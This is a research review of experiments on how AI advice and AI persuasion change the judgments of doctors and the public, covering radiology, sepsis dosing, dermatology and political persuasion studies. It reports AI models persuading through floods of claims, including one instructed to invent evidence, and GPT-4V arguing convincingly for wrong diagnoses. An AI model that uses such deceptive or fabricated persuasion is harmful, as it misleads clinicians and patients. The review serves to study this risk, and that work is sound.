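The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the number by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on their own starting view, both equal to 1. The researchers treated probabilities below 5 per cent as 5 and those above 95 as 95, and found best-fitting values of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. If a radiologist at 20 per cent sees a prediction that should multiply the odds by four, full weight on both would move the radiologist to 50 per cent, but the estimated weights give only about 30 per cent.

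Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. It is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They also found that radiologists mistakenly treated all the information from the AI as new, although some of it overlapped with what they had already seen in the same X-ray. This is how they could give the AI too little weight in general and still end up further from the specialists on particular cases.

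Agarwal and colleagues released the first version of this study in July 2023, and other researchers have since reused its data. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that the radiologists' accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.09 to 90.61 per cent. In Agarwal and colleagues' own summary, the same radiologists' decisions were correct only 73 per cent of the time. Martin checked whether each probability fell on the correct side of 50 per cent for 15 findings. The 73 per cent figure comes from recommendations to treat or follow up on two broad findings, so neither number measures radiologists' accuracy in general.

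### Doses, where nobody knows the right answer

Accuracy is not a useful measure when experts disagree about what is correct. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give, and practice varies widely. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, therefore measured how far information shifted the dose.

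The researchers recruited 86 intensive-care doctors, each of whom prescribed hourly doses for 16 patients on a computer, the first four as practice. For some patients, a doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestions with a list of the five features that had most influenced them. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for that patient without asking any doctor to prescribe for the same patient twice.

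| Information shown | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These are average differences from the doses of doctors who saw only the medical data. The differences were statistically significant for the two AI conditions but not for other doctors' doses. The explanation had no noticeable effect.

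A dose is concrete, and changing it would affect a real patient. But Nagendran and colleagues counted 50 ml too much and 50 ml too little as the same difference. Doctors also disagree with one another when they have seen no advice, so some difference would appear by chance. A signed measure, which counts movement towards the suggested dose as positive and movement away from it as negative, would be better for studying persuasion.

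Later studies put doctors in a more realistic setting and made some of the AI's advice dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive-care unit, and a researcher playing the nurse asked them for a prescription before they saw the AI's suggestion. The researchers had designed each suggestion to be safe or unsafe, so they could partly judge whether a doctor was right to follow it, even where the ideal dose is unknown. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a simulation with six patients changed their prescription in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the AI's.

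### Confidence

Confidence can change while the diagnosis stays the same. Pálfi and colleagues asked GPs for the narrowest range they were almost certain contained their estimate. After seeing the algorithm's figure, the GPs narrowed this range in 41 per cent of responses and widened it in 17 per cent. The range tended to narrow more when the algorithm's figure was closer to the GP's first estimate.

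If a doctor becomes more confident because an AI gives the same opinion, that is weak evidence of persuasion, since the doctor's opinion hasn't changed. A fall in confidence can be stronger evidence. Someone who wants doctors to stop prescribing a drug may only need to raise enough doubt about it, without convincing them that it is harmful. A test that recorded only the final choice could miss that doubt until it was strong enough to change a prescription.

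Confidence before the conversation also helps predict how much clinicians will change their estimates. GPs who gave narrower ranges changed theirs less. Whether that is good depends on whether their confidence was justified, which researchers call calibration. Martin measured it for the radiologists as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Among radiologists about equally accurate without AI, the better calibrated ones gained more from it, by about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation of calibration. The difference is small, and it doesn't show that training doctors to be better calibrated would help them use AI.

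The intensive-care experiment suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on asking clinicians whether the AI influenced them. Doctors who rated the AI's explanations as useful did not follow the explained suggestions any more closely than doctors who found the explanations useless.

### Scoring the reasoning

Researchers can examine how a clinician reached a conclusion instead of the conclusion itself. In *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions and disease progression*, physicians wrote out how they would question, examine, test and treat a simulated patient. Two trained physicians independently marked each response against 61 to 74 criteria, and a third settled disagreements. None of the three knew which arm of the trial a response came from, so their expectations could not bias the scores.

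Such scores can show that a doctor has stopped considering an alternative diagnosis, even if the final answer is unchanged. But they measure thoroughness better than belief. A doctor who copies a chatbot's long, well-organised list of possibilities will score well without necessarily believing any of it. Blinding may also fail if the raters recognise a chatbot's style.

Script concordance tests come closer to measuring how a clinician thinks. The examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis, learns a new fact, and rates how it affects the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, a doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung as the cause of a patient's sudden chest pain, then learns that the patient got off a long flight yesterday. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format as a way to assess reasoning in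 uncertain situations. Examinees earn the most credit for the answer that most members of an expert panel chose.

A persuasion study could give such a test before and after the conversation. If a chatbot has convinced a doctor that long flights hardly matter, the doctor's answer should fall from +2 or +1 towards 0, for this patient and for others. Such a change could affect many later diagnoses. But the scale records only the size of the step, not the doctor's starting probability, and a +1 means something different at 2 per cent than at 50 per cent.

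The usual scoring is also a problem because it gives credit for agreeing with the panel, so a doctor who learns something true that the panel didn't know will lose marks. For studying persuasion, it would make more sense to ignore the panel and compare each doctor's answers before and after the persuasion attempt. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* also mentions criticism that the five-point scale invites misunderstanding, and a proposal to use three points instead. Guessing seems to be less of a worry. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) found that a simulated examinee who answered at random scored two standard deviations below the average of real examinees.

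### Do answers on paper match practice?

Nearly all of these measures rely on vignettes, and a doctor may treat an imaginary patient differently from a real one. To compare the two, the physician John Peabody and his colleagues sent actors trained to play patients into clinics unannounced, and the actors recorded what each doctor did. Doctors also worked through vignettes of the same cases, and the researchers scored the medical records from the actors' visits.

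*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports that 20 doctors met 76.2 per cent of the quality criteria when visited by actors posing as patients, 71.0 per cent on vignettes and 65.6 per cent according to their records. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) reports nearly the same pattern in a study of 116 physicians, with scores of 73, 68 and 63 per cent. Measured against the actors' visits, vignettes were therefore about five points too low on average, but more accurate than the records.

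A five-point error would matter little to a persuasion test if it were constant, because it would affect the treated and control groups equally. But the error may vary, because agreeing with a chatbot about an imaginary patient can't harm anyone, while acting on its claim with a real patient could. Peabody's studies compared the quality of ordinary care and did not test whether doctors change their minds as readily in the clinic as on paper.

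Vignettes can also be wrong about individual doctors even when the averages are close. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* describes a similar comparison in seven Chinese provinces, with 146 pairs of scores, each pair from the same provider. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for physical examination and about zero for ordering tests. At least in those clinics, vignette scores didn't predict which doctors would order the appropriate tests.

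QURE Healthcare, which owns a widely used set of vignettes, is Peabody's first listed affiliation in Peabody, DeMaria and colleagues (2017), *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries*. The earlier results still count, but this commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to independent checks like the Chinese one. Vignettes have had little checking for some kinds of care. Nobody had validated them for complex emergency management before *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*.

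Researchers can measure what doctors later prescribe, order or write in their reports, which avoids relying on imaginary patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent.

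This may be persuasion on a large scale, perhaps because the radiologists learned from experience that the tool was usually right. But the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, and busier radiologists may question the tool less. Also, when a radiologist agrees with the AI, the record doesn't show whether the radiologist would have spotted the clot alone. Records show real behaviour but rarely the belief behind it, and they contain errors. In another of Peabody's studies, medical records were wrong about the doctor's diagnosis 43 per cent of the time.

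### When measuring changes the answer

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers to suit the researchers. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, told 50 physicians in advance that the study was about how an AI system might influence clinical decisions. The physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions, received help from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. A researcher observed them throughout in a video meeting. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. Because every physician got help from GPT-4, the study cannot separate the effect of its advice from the effect of a second chance to answer or a wish to seem open to new technology.

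The layout of a questionnaire can influence people's answers. Pálfi and colleagues showed GPs their first answers next to the algorithm's figure and asked whether they wished to revise them. GPs who wanted to keep an answer had to retype it, so that they wouldn't keep it just to save effort. This was sensible, but asking the same question twice also suggests that the first answer needs work. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to report what they think. Agarwal and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group of radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the AI's effect was much the same with and without the offer.

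The first rating can also act as an anchor. Once doctors have written down 20 per cent, they may stay near it to be consistent, and the study will then understate how persuasive the AI is. Leaving out the first rating, as Nagendran and colleagues did, avoids this but requires more participants, because researchers can no longer compare each doctor's ratings before and after the advice. Doctors who see the AI's answer before forming their own may also anchor on that answer. *Do as AI say* suggests this as one reason why physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice.

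Agarwal and colleagues dealt with anchoring by spacing out the measurements. Some of their radiologists judged the same patients four times, with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. They moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. This meant that earlier answers weren't influencing later ones. It also shows that advice about a single patient can have only a brief effect.

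A more general lesson may last longer. As the GPs worked through their 20 cases over two days, their first estimates, given before they saw the algorithm's figure for that patient, moved closer to the algorithm's. They seem to have learned roughly how much risk goes with which symptoms. A false claim about a drug is also general, and a cardiologist who accepts it may apply it to every suitable patient. Follow-up should therefore test clinicians on new cases some weeks later, without a chatbot. By then some of them will have looked the claim up or mentioned it to a colleague, so the result will also show how well ordinary practice corrects a false belief.

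## Persuasion experiments on the public: prior knowledge and tailored messages

Persuasion experiments on the public include very few specialists, but their participants differ in how much they know. If well-informed participants barely changed their views while the others changed theirs a lot, that would be some reason to expect specialists to resist persuasion too. So far the evidence suggests a small difference at most, and the best of it is about how much more persuasive AI is than humans, rather than how much AI changes people's views.

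Some experiments also test messages tailored to what the persuader knows about the recipient. It matters how much tailoring adds to persuasion, because anyone who wanted to persuade doctors could write specifically for them.

### AI against human persuaders

Early experiments suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, found through a literature search that ended in May 2025. AI's average advantage over human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The results varied widely, and chance explains only about a quarter of the variation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now outdated.

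The same analysis suggested that AI did better on health than on politics, after allowing for the model and the format. That would matter for medicine, but Hölbling and colleagues estimated five such differences from only 12 results, and a convincing pattern can easily appear by chance in so few.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer models were clearly more persuasive than humans in conversation. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific participants, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had each had a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

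In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points compared with a neutral chat, and in the first it moved opinion 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In the third, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the policy position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

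The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting persuadees give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with those who had a neutral chat, those who talked with AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers questioned persuadees again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

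### Do better-informed people resist more?

AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The samples were large enough that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is tempting to conclude that knowledge protects people against AI, but the comparison does not show that. AI's total effect has two parts:

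AI's effect = human persuaders' effect + AI's lead

AI's lead over human persuaders can be 7 points among less informed people and 5.4 points among better informed people whether or not knowledge protects against AI persuasion. If human persuaders move both groups by 7 points, AI moves the less informed by 14 points and the better informed by 12.4, so knowledge offers a little protection. If human persuaders instead move the less informed by 7 points and the better informed by 9, perhaps because informed people follow a short argument more easily, AI moves the two groups by 14 and 14.4 points, and knowledge offers no protection.

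People who know more about an issue are also likely to care more about it, have more schooling and hold firmer opinions. Researchers can randomly assign the persuader but not participants' knowledge, so any of these traits could explain the gap.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested several traits that might affect how receptive people are to a model's political views. The effect was about the same regardless of how widely people followed the news, whether they were familiar with language models, or whether they trusted them. However, following the news widely is only a rough sign of knowing about a particular issue.

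*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of expertise. Participants made a ranking and then received personalised advice from an AI that favoured a different ranking. Those who rated their own expertise as high moved less towards the AI's ranking than those who rated it as low, and said the AI had influenced them less, even though they reported more moral trust in it. The researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test, and self-rated expertise may partly measure confidence.

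The same study casts doubt on whether scepticism protects people from persuasion. Participants who started further from the AI's ranking were more likely to think its advice wrong, yet they moved further towards it. The study also cites an experiment on deceptive persuasion in which people doubted parts of an AI's argument but its overall presentation still influenced them, particularly if they knew little about the topic. Someone may sense that an argument is flawed without knowing enough to explain the flaw, which a specialist is better placed to do.

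### Why AI may persuade by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's lead comes mainly from how many factual claims it can make in a short time. To test this, they limited the AI to roughly the message length and writing speed of a debater. They also gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
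|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuadees rated its arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted AI's and said they had learned less, by a similar margin. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them were only 6 or 7 points lower, which suggests that the restriction mostly removed information.

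Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI hardly differed in persuasive effect.

However, the restriction changed the replies' length, speed and number of claims all at once. A person who waits a minute and a half for each short reply may also lose interest or have more time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which favours the information-based explanation, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone.

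In their 2025 work, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to different persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appeals to people's moral values, and a method that begins by listening at length. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points to the effect of simply telling them to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

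### What a flood of claims would do to a specialist

It is still unclear why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons in the 2026 study, and these lead to different predictions for specialists.

Each claim may simply add a little evidence, in which case specialists should move less because they already know many of the facts. Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims, and each new claim adds 0.3 points while each familiar one adds nothing. A layperson who has heard two of the claims before would move 5.4 points, while a cardiologist who has heard 16 would move 1.2. This would also help explain why AI's lead is smaller among better-informed people, since they would already know more of the additional claims AI makes.

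Alternatively, a long list may work because it is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. A specialist has heard the usual arguments and may have rejected them, but one unfamiliar trial could still change their mind. Models can draw on an enormous literature, and no cardiologist has read every trial in the field. If so, specialists might be only slightly harder to persuade than laypeople, and the claims that persuaded them would be more technical.

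People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Specialists need this shortcut less, but they might still use it when they are tired or when claims arrive faster than they can check them. If so, the speed of the conversation would be particularly important in tests on specialists.

Specialists should differ most from laypeople in how they respond to false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether persuadees felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who had heard many false claims felt they had learned a lot.

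A specialist who recognises one false claim may start to distrust the rest. How often that happens depends on how many false claims there are and how easy they are to spot:

chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − share of claims that are false × chance of noticing each one)^(number of claims)

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 19 per cent of claims as inaccurate. At that rate, in a conversation with 37 claims, a specialist who notices 30 per cent of the false ones would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 13 per cent for a layperson who notices 2 per cent.

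Newer models may remove much of this advantage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of what happens when chatbots disclose that they are trying to persuade, used a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7 per cent of its claims passed an accuracy check. If the other 4.3 per cent were false, the same specialist's chance of catching a false claim would fall from 89 to 38 per cent. These calculations assume that all false claims are equally easy to notice, which is unlikely, but they show why a more accurate persuader could be more dangerous to experts when it does say something false.

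The 2025 results suggested a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever a lie would be more persuasive, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often but was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. Laypeople apparently respond to a large number of plausible claims whether or not they are true, so a persuader loses little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth and may gain some with specialists.

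### Does tailoring help?

Studies of tailored messages have produced conflicting results. According to a review of earlier work by Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that an AI's messages were significantly more persuasive when it adapted them to a person's psychological profile. In experiments on AI persuasion strategies, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages did little better than a generic one.

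*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had participants debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave half of these opponents basic social and demographic facts about the participant. When the human and AI opponents differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. The paper also expresses this result as an 81 per cent increase in the odds of greater agreement (64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1).

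That figure compares a tailored AI with people, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using an AI. Measuring the effect of tailoring alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

Hackenburg and colleagues made that kind of comparison on a much larger scale in 2025. In their first experiment, they gave some models each participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Later they added facts such as age, education, party and political knowledge, and used personal information to train models or to choose the most promising of several draft replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than one point.

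Most experiments cannot reliably detect a gain that small. Suppose a study has 150 people in each group and their adjusted ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the study can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. If small studies test many kinds of tailoring and the significant results get the most attention, tailoring will look more effective than it is.

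Tailoring messages to political identity has also given weak results. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans and showed them to 4,955 Americans. Overall, messages in the language of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those in the other party's language or ordinary GPT-4 messages.

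The choice of control affected the results on particular issues. Messages claiming that American elections are rigged were 4.3 points more persuasive when written in the language of the reader's own party than in that of the other party. The advantage over ordinary messages was only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the apparent benefit of a matching message may therefore come from avoiding the other party's language. The impersonation was also unconvincing, since participants correctly identified the model's supposed party only 46 per cent of the time.

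| Study | What the AI adapted its messages to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Untailored AI messages | Tailored messages more persuasive |
| Salvi and colleagues | Social and demographic facts | Human opponents | AI more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of pairs that differed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Initial opinion and reasons, later also demographic and political facts | AI conversations without this information | 0.43 points more persuasive |
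| Hackenburg and colleagues, party language | Political party | The other party's language, or ordinary GPT-4 messages | No significant overall gain |

Differences in format may explain part of the disagreement. A persuader who sends a single message has to guess what the reader cares about, so a profile can help. In a conversation, even an AI without a profile can respond to the views and objections people reveal, so the control conversations in the 2025 experiments already involved some tailoring. A profile showing that someone worries about energy bills, for example, adds little if the person says so in their first reply.

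### Writing for doctors

Tailoring only works if different people respond differently to the same message. Suppose half of an audience moves 10 points after hearing about costs and 6 after hearing about fairness, while the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves the audience 8 points on average, and sending each half the message that moves it more raises the average to 10. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small 2025 result as evidence that people's responses to political messages do not differ much.

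Doctors and laypeople may differ in how they respond to medical claims much more than members of the public differ in how they respond to political ones. A cardiologist may want to know a trial's design, its exclusions and the absolute reduction in risk, while a patient may find the same details useless. The small gain from tailoring political messages to individual members of the public is therefore weak evidence of how much would be gained by tailoring medical messages to doctors as a group.

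Among these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to tailoring by expertise in 2025, when they used personal information that included the persuadee's education and a political knowledge score. But they tested these together with age, party and other facts, so the separate contribution of education and knowledge is unknown. Knowing that someone has a master's degree is also much less informative than knowing that the person is a cardiologist.

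To test tailoring by profession, researchers could have the same model write three versions of an argument for cardiologists to read. All three would argue for the same claim, but one would be written for a general audience, one for cardiologists, and one for another profession, such as accountants. Comparing the first two would show whether writing for cardiologists helps, and the version for accountants would show how much harm the wrong tailoring does. Researchers would need to count the claims in each version, because the one for cardiologists will probably contain more technical facts, which could persuade laypeople too.

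### From the informed public to specialists

Even a precise estimate of how knowledge affects persuasion in the public would be a poor guide to persuading specialists, because few members of the public know as much as specialists do. Suppose less informed people score 2 on a knowledge test, better-informed people 4 and specialists 12. AI's lead over human persuaders falls from 7.0 points at a score of 2 to 5.4 at a score of 4, or 0.8 points for each additional mark on the test. If the lead kept falling at that rate, it would be −1.0 at a score of 12, meaning that human persuaders would do better than AI with specialists.

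The line could equally flatten. In the older experiment by Wood and colleagues, people with moderate knowledge responded much like people with a lot. If the pattern is similar here, AI would keep a lead of about 5 points even among specialists. We can't tell which possibility is right using data from people who score between 2 and 4. AI kept its lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined in 2026, which is good evidence that the lead holds generally among people who take online surveys.

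Crude measures of knowledge make the problem worse. In the 2025 experiments, the political knowledge score came from two multiple-choice questions about how many members the UK Parliament has and how often the country elects them. Each had four possible answers, so someone who guessed both times had a 44 per cent chance of getting at least one right. Such a quiz may distinguish people who follow politics from people who don't, but not a well-read voter from a professor of constitutional law, and it doesn't test knowledge of the policy under discussion.

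Random errors in measuring knowledge usually make it look less important than it is. If half of the variation in scores reflects real knowledge and half reflects luck, the estimated effect of each point of knowledge will be about half its true size. A study could therefore find that knowledge hardly matters because it measured knowledge badly. Self-ratings add a different error, since they group people who overrate themselves with real experts.

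Knowledge also helps people less when they judge political claims. One of the policies in the 2025 experiments was to cut UK carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. A climate scientist knows far more than most people about the consequences of emissions, but may be no better at deciding how much a family should pay to prevent them. Medical claims usually depend more on facts, so expertise could protect people against false ones much better than the political experiments suggest.

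## Experiments that compare experts with less expert people

Testing whether training protects people against false medical claims requires giving the same AI advice to people with different amounts of training. A few experiments come close to this. Most suggest that wrong advice does less damage to more experienced professionals, although even specialists follow much of it. The best-known result, that wrong advice hardly affects primary care physicians, is weaker evidence than it seems because those physicians were usually wrong before they saw the AI's advice.

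### The dermatology study

That result comes from experiments that Xu and colleagues ran in 2024. A tutorial taught the 623 laypeople the standard checklist for melanoma, which covers features such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. Each of them then classified 12 photographs of moles as melanomas or harmless. An AI system also classified each mole, and the researchers picked the photographs so that it was right about exactly 10 of every participant's 12.

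The 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students instead diagnosed skin diseases from 12 photographs, and could give up to three ranked diagnoses for each. A different AI system suggested a diagnosis and was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average.

Every participant answered twice for each photograph. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned about half to answer first alone and then with the AI's help. The rest gave their first answer with the AI's answer on the screen and reconsidered after it disappeared.

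The researchers also varied what the AI showed. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and its confidence. Others also got a heat map of the areas that most influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar photographs, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis another AI system had made, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain the reasons. When that system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that the two halves of the mole did not match. The study is closer to persuasion than most research on AI advice because GPT-4V always argued for the conclusion it was given, although nobody told it to persuade anyone.

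The table shows how many percentage points the laypeople's accuracy changed when they saw the AI's help after answering alone.

| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

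These figures come from the preprint. When *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, Xu quoted a gain of about 13 and a loss of about 21 for the written explanations, according to Columbia DBMI.

GPT-4V's explanations helped overall only because the AI was usually right. With 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the average effect is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. If the effects of right and wrong answers stayed the same, an AI that was right less than 61 per cent of the time would have left laypeople worse off than no AI.

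Wrong advice changed laypeople's accuracy more than right advice did because they had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to correct. They were right about 70 per cent of the time on their own, so right advice could add at most 30 points, while wrong advice could take away as many as 70. Right advice with GPT-4V's explanations corrected about 44 per cent of their mistakes, and wrong advice spoiled about 30 per cent of their correct answers, so the table doesn't show that wrong advice is more persuasive. Both percentages are rough, because the photographs that fooled the AI were probably harder for people too.

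The written explanations seem to have made laypeople follow the AI more. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with GPT-4V's explanations and 23.2 points with the diagnosis alone. The extra 11.3 points are probably not due to chance, but the margin of error runs from 1 to nearly 22 points, so the true effect could be small.

Laypeople also had trouble judging the explanations. Three dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained 9 to 12 points more from GPT-4V's text than from equally poor heat maps or sets of similar photographs. Their misplaced trust did no harm in these cases because the diagnosis was correct.

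### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". They think laypeople use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to check a diagnosis they already have in mind.

The data can provide little evidence for this theory, although it is sensible. The physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5 per cent, so wrong advice could have lowered it by at most 11.5 percentage points. The laypeople's accuracy fell by more than that with each of the four kinds of support.

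This is a floor effect, a failure to detect harm because scores were already near the bottom of the scale. Suppose wrong advice with GPT-4V's explanations turned 30 per cent of the physicians' correct answers into wrong ones, roughly as it did for laypeople. Their accuracy would fall by about 3.5 percentage points. If the researchers assigned the physicians evenly to the eight conditions, about 19 answered alone and then saw GPT-4V's explanations. Together they saw about 48 cases in which the AI was wrong, and would have got five or six of them right unaided. Losing 30 per cent of those would mean fewer than two answers, which no analysis could reliably detect.

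Laypeople might have looked just as resilient on the physicians' task. Lutton (2026) describes a *JAMA Dermatology* study in which people using ordinary web searching correctly named skin conditions from photographs 7.9 per cent of the time. Wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by no more than about 8 points, so a careless reader might have concluded that they resisted it too.

Accuracy is an especially poor measure of persuasion here. These doctors are wrong nearly nine times in ten, so wrong advice will usually replace one mistake with another. Xu and colleagues recorded every diagnosis, so they could still count how often physicians wrote down the AI's specific wrong diagnosis.

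With the AI's help, the physicians' first choice was right about 33 per cent of the time, and one of their three choices was right about 60 per cent of the time. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases, so the physicians put its correct answer first in at most 42 per cent of those cases and listed it somewhere in up to 75 per cent. They seem to have noted the AI's suggestion without fully committing to it. If they treated wrong suggestions the same way, they listed many of those too.

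The physicians may have treated right and wrong suggestions differently. Recognising a disease is easier than naming it, so a doctor who would never have thought of pityriasis rosea may see at once that the suggestion fits the rash. A wrong suggestion would not bring that recognition. If this happened, the physicians were telling good advice from bad, as the firewall theory predicts. The published accuracy figures are compatible both with this explanation and with the physicians having treated right and wrong suggestions alike.

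Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may take on an AI's mistakes when a case is hard. They point to an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI system that was only 47 per cent accurate widened the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and on dark skin.

The laypeople's and physicians' studies differed in other ways that could have affected the result. Laypeople had two options, so the only alternative for anyone who doubted their own answer was the AI's. Physicians could keep their own diagnosis and list the AI's second. GPT-4V also wrote separate explanations for each audience. When writing for laypeople, it had instructions to follow the checklist that the tutorial had just taught them, which probably made its wrong explanations especially convincing.

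### Who counts as deferential?

Comparing the physicians with the medical students avoids the problem of different tasks. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other traits, they found that students were 6.7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 13 points.

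Unfortunately, people can earn this label without deferring to anyone. A physician who ignores the AI completely, and is right 11.5 per cent of the time, will miss two given cases with a probability of:

(1 − 0.115)² = 0.78

So ignorance alone would make about 78 per cent of physicians miss both of the cases where the AI was wrong. For physicians who had three such cases, the figure is 69 per cent. The label works much better for laypeople, because at 69.7 per cent accuracy only about 9 per cent would miss both cases on their own.

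Ignorance could also explain the gap between students and physicians. If students working without the AI were right 7.8 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of them would miss two cases, which alone would put them 6.7 points above the physicians. Xu and colleagues adjusted for how much participants said they knew about skin disease, but this probably removes only part of the problem. They also report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, which is consistent with real deference. The students probably did defer more, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

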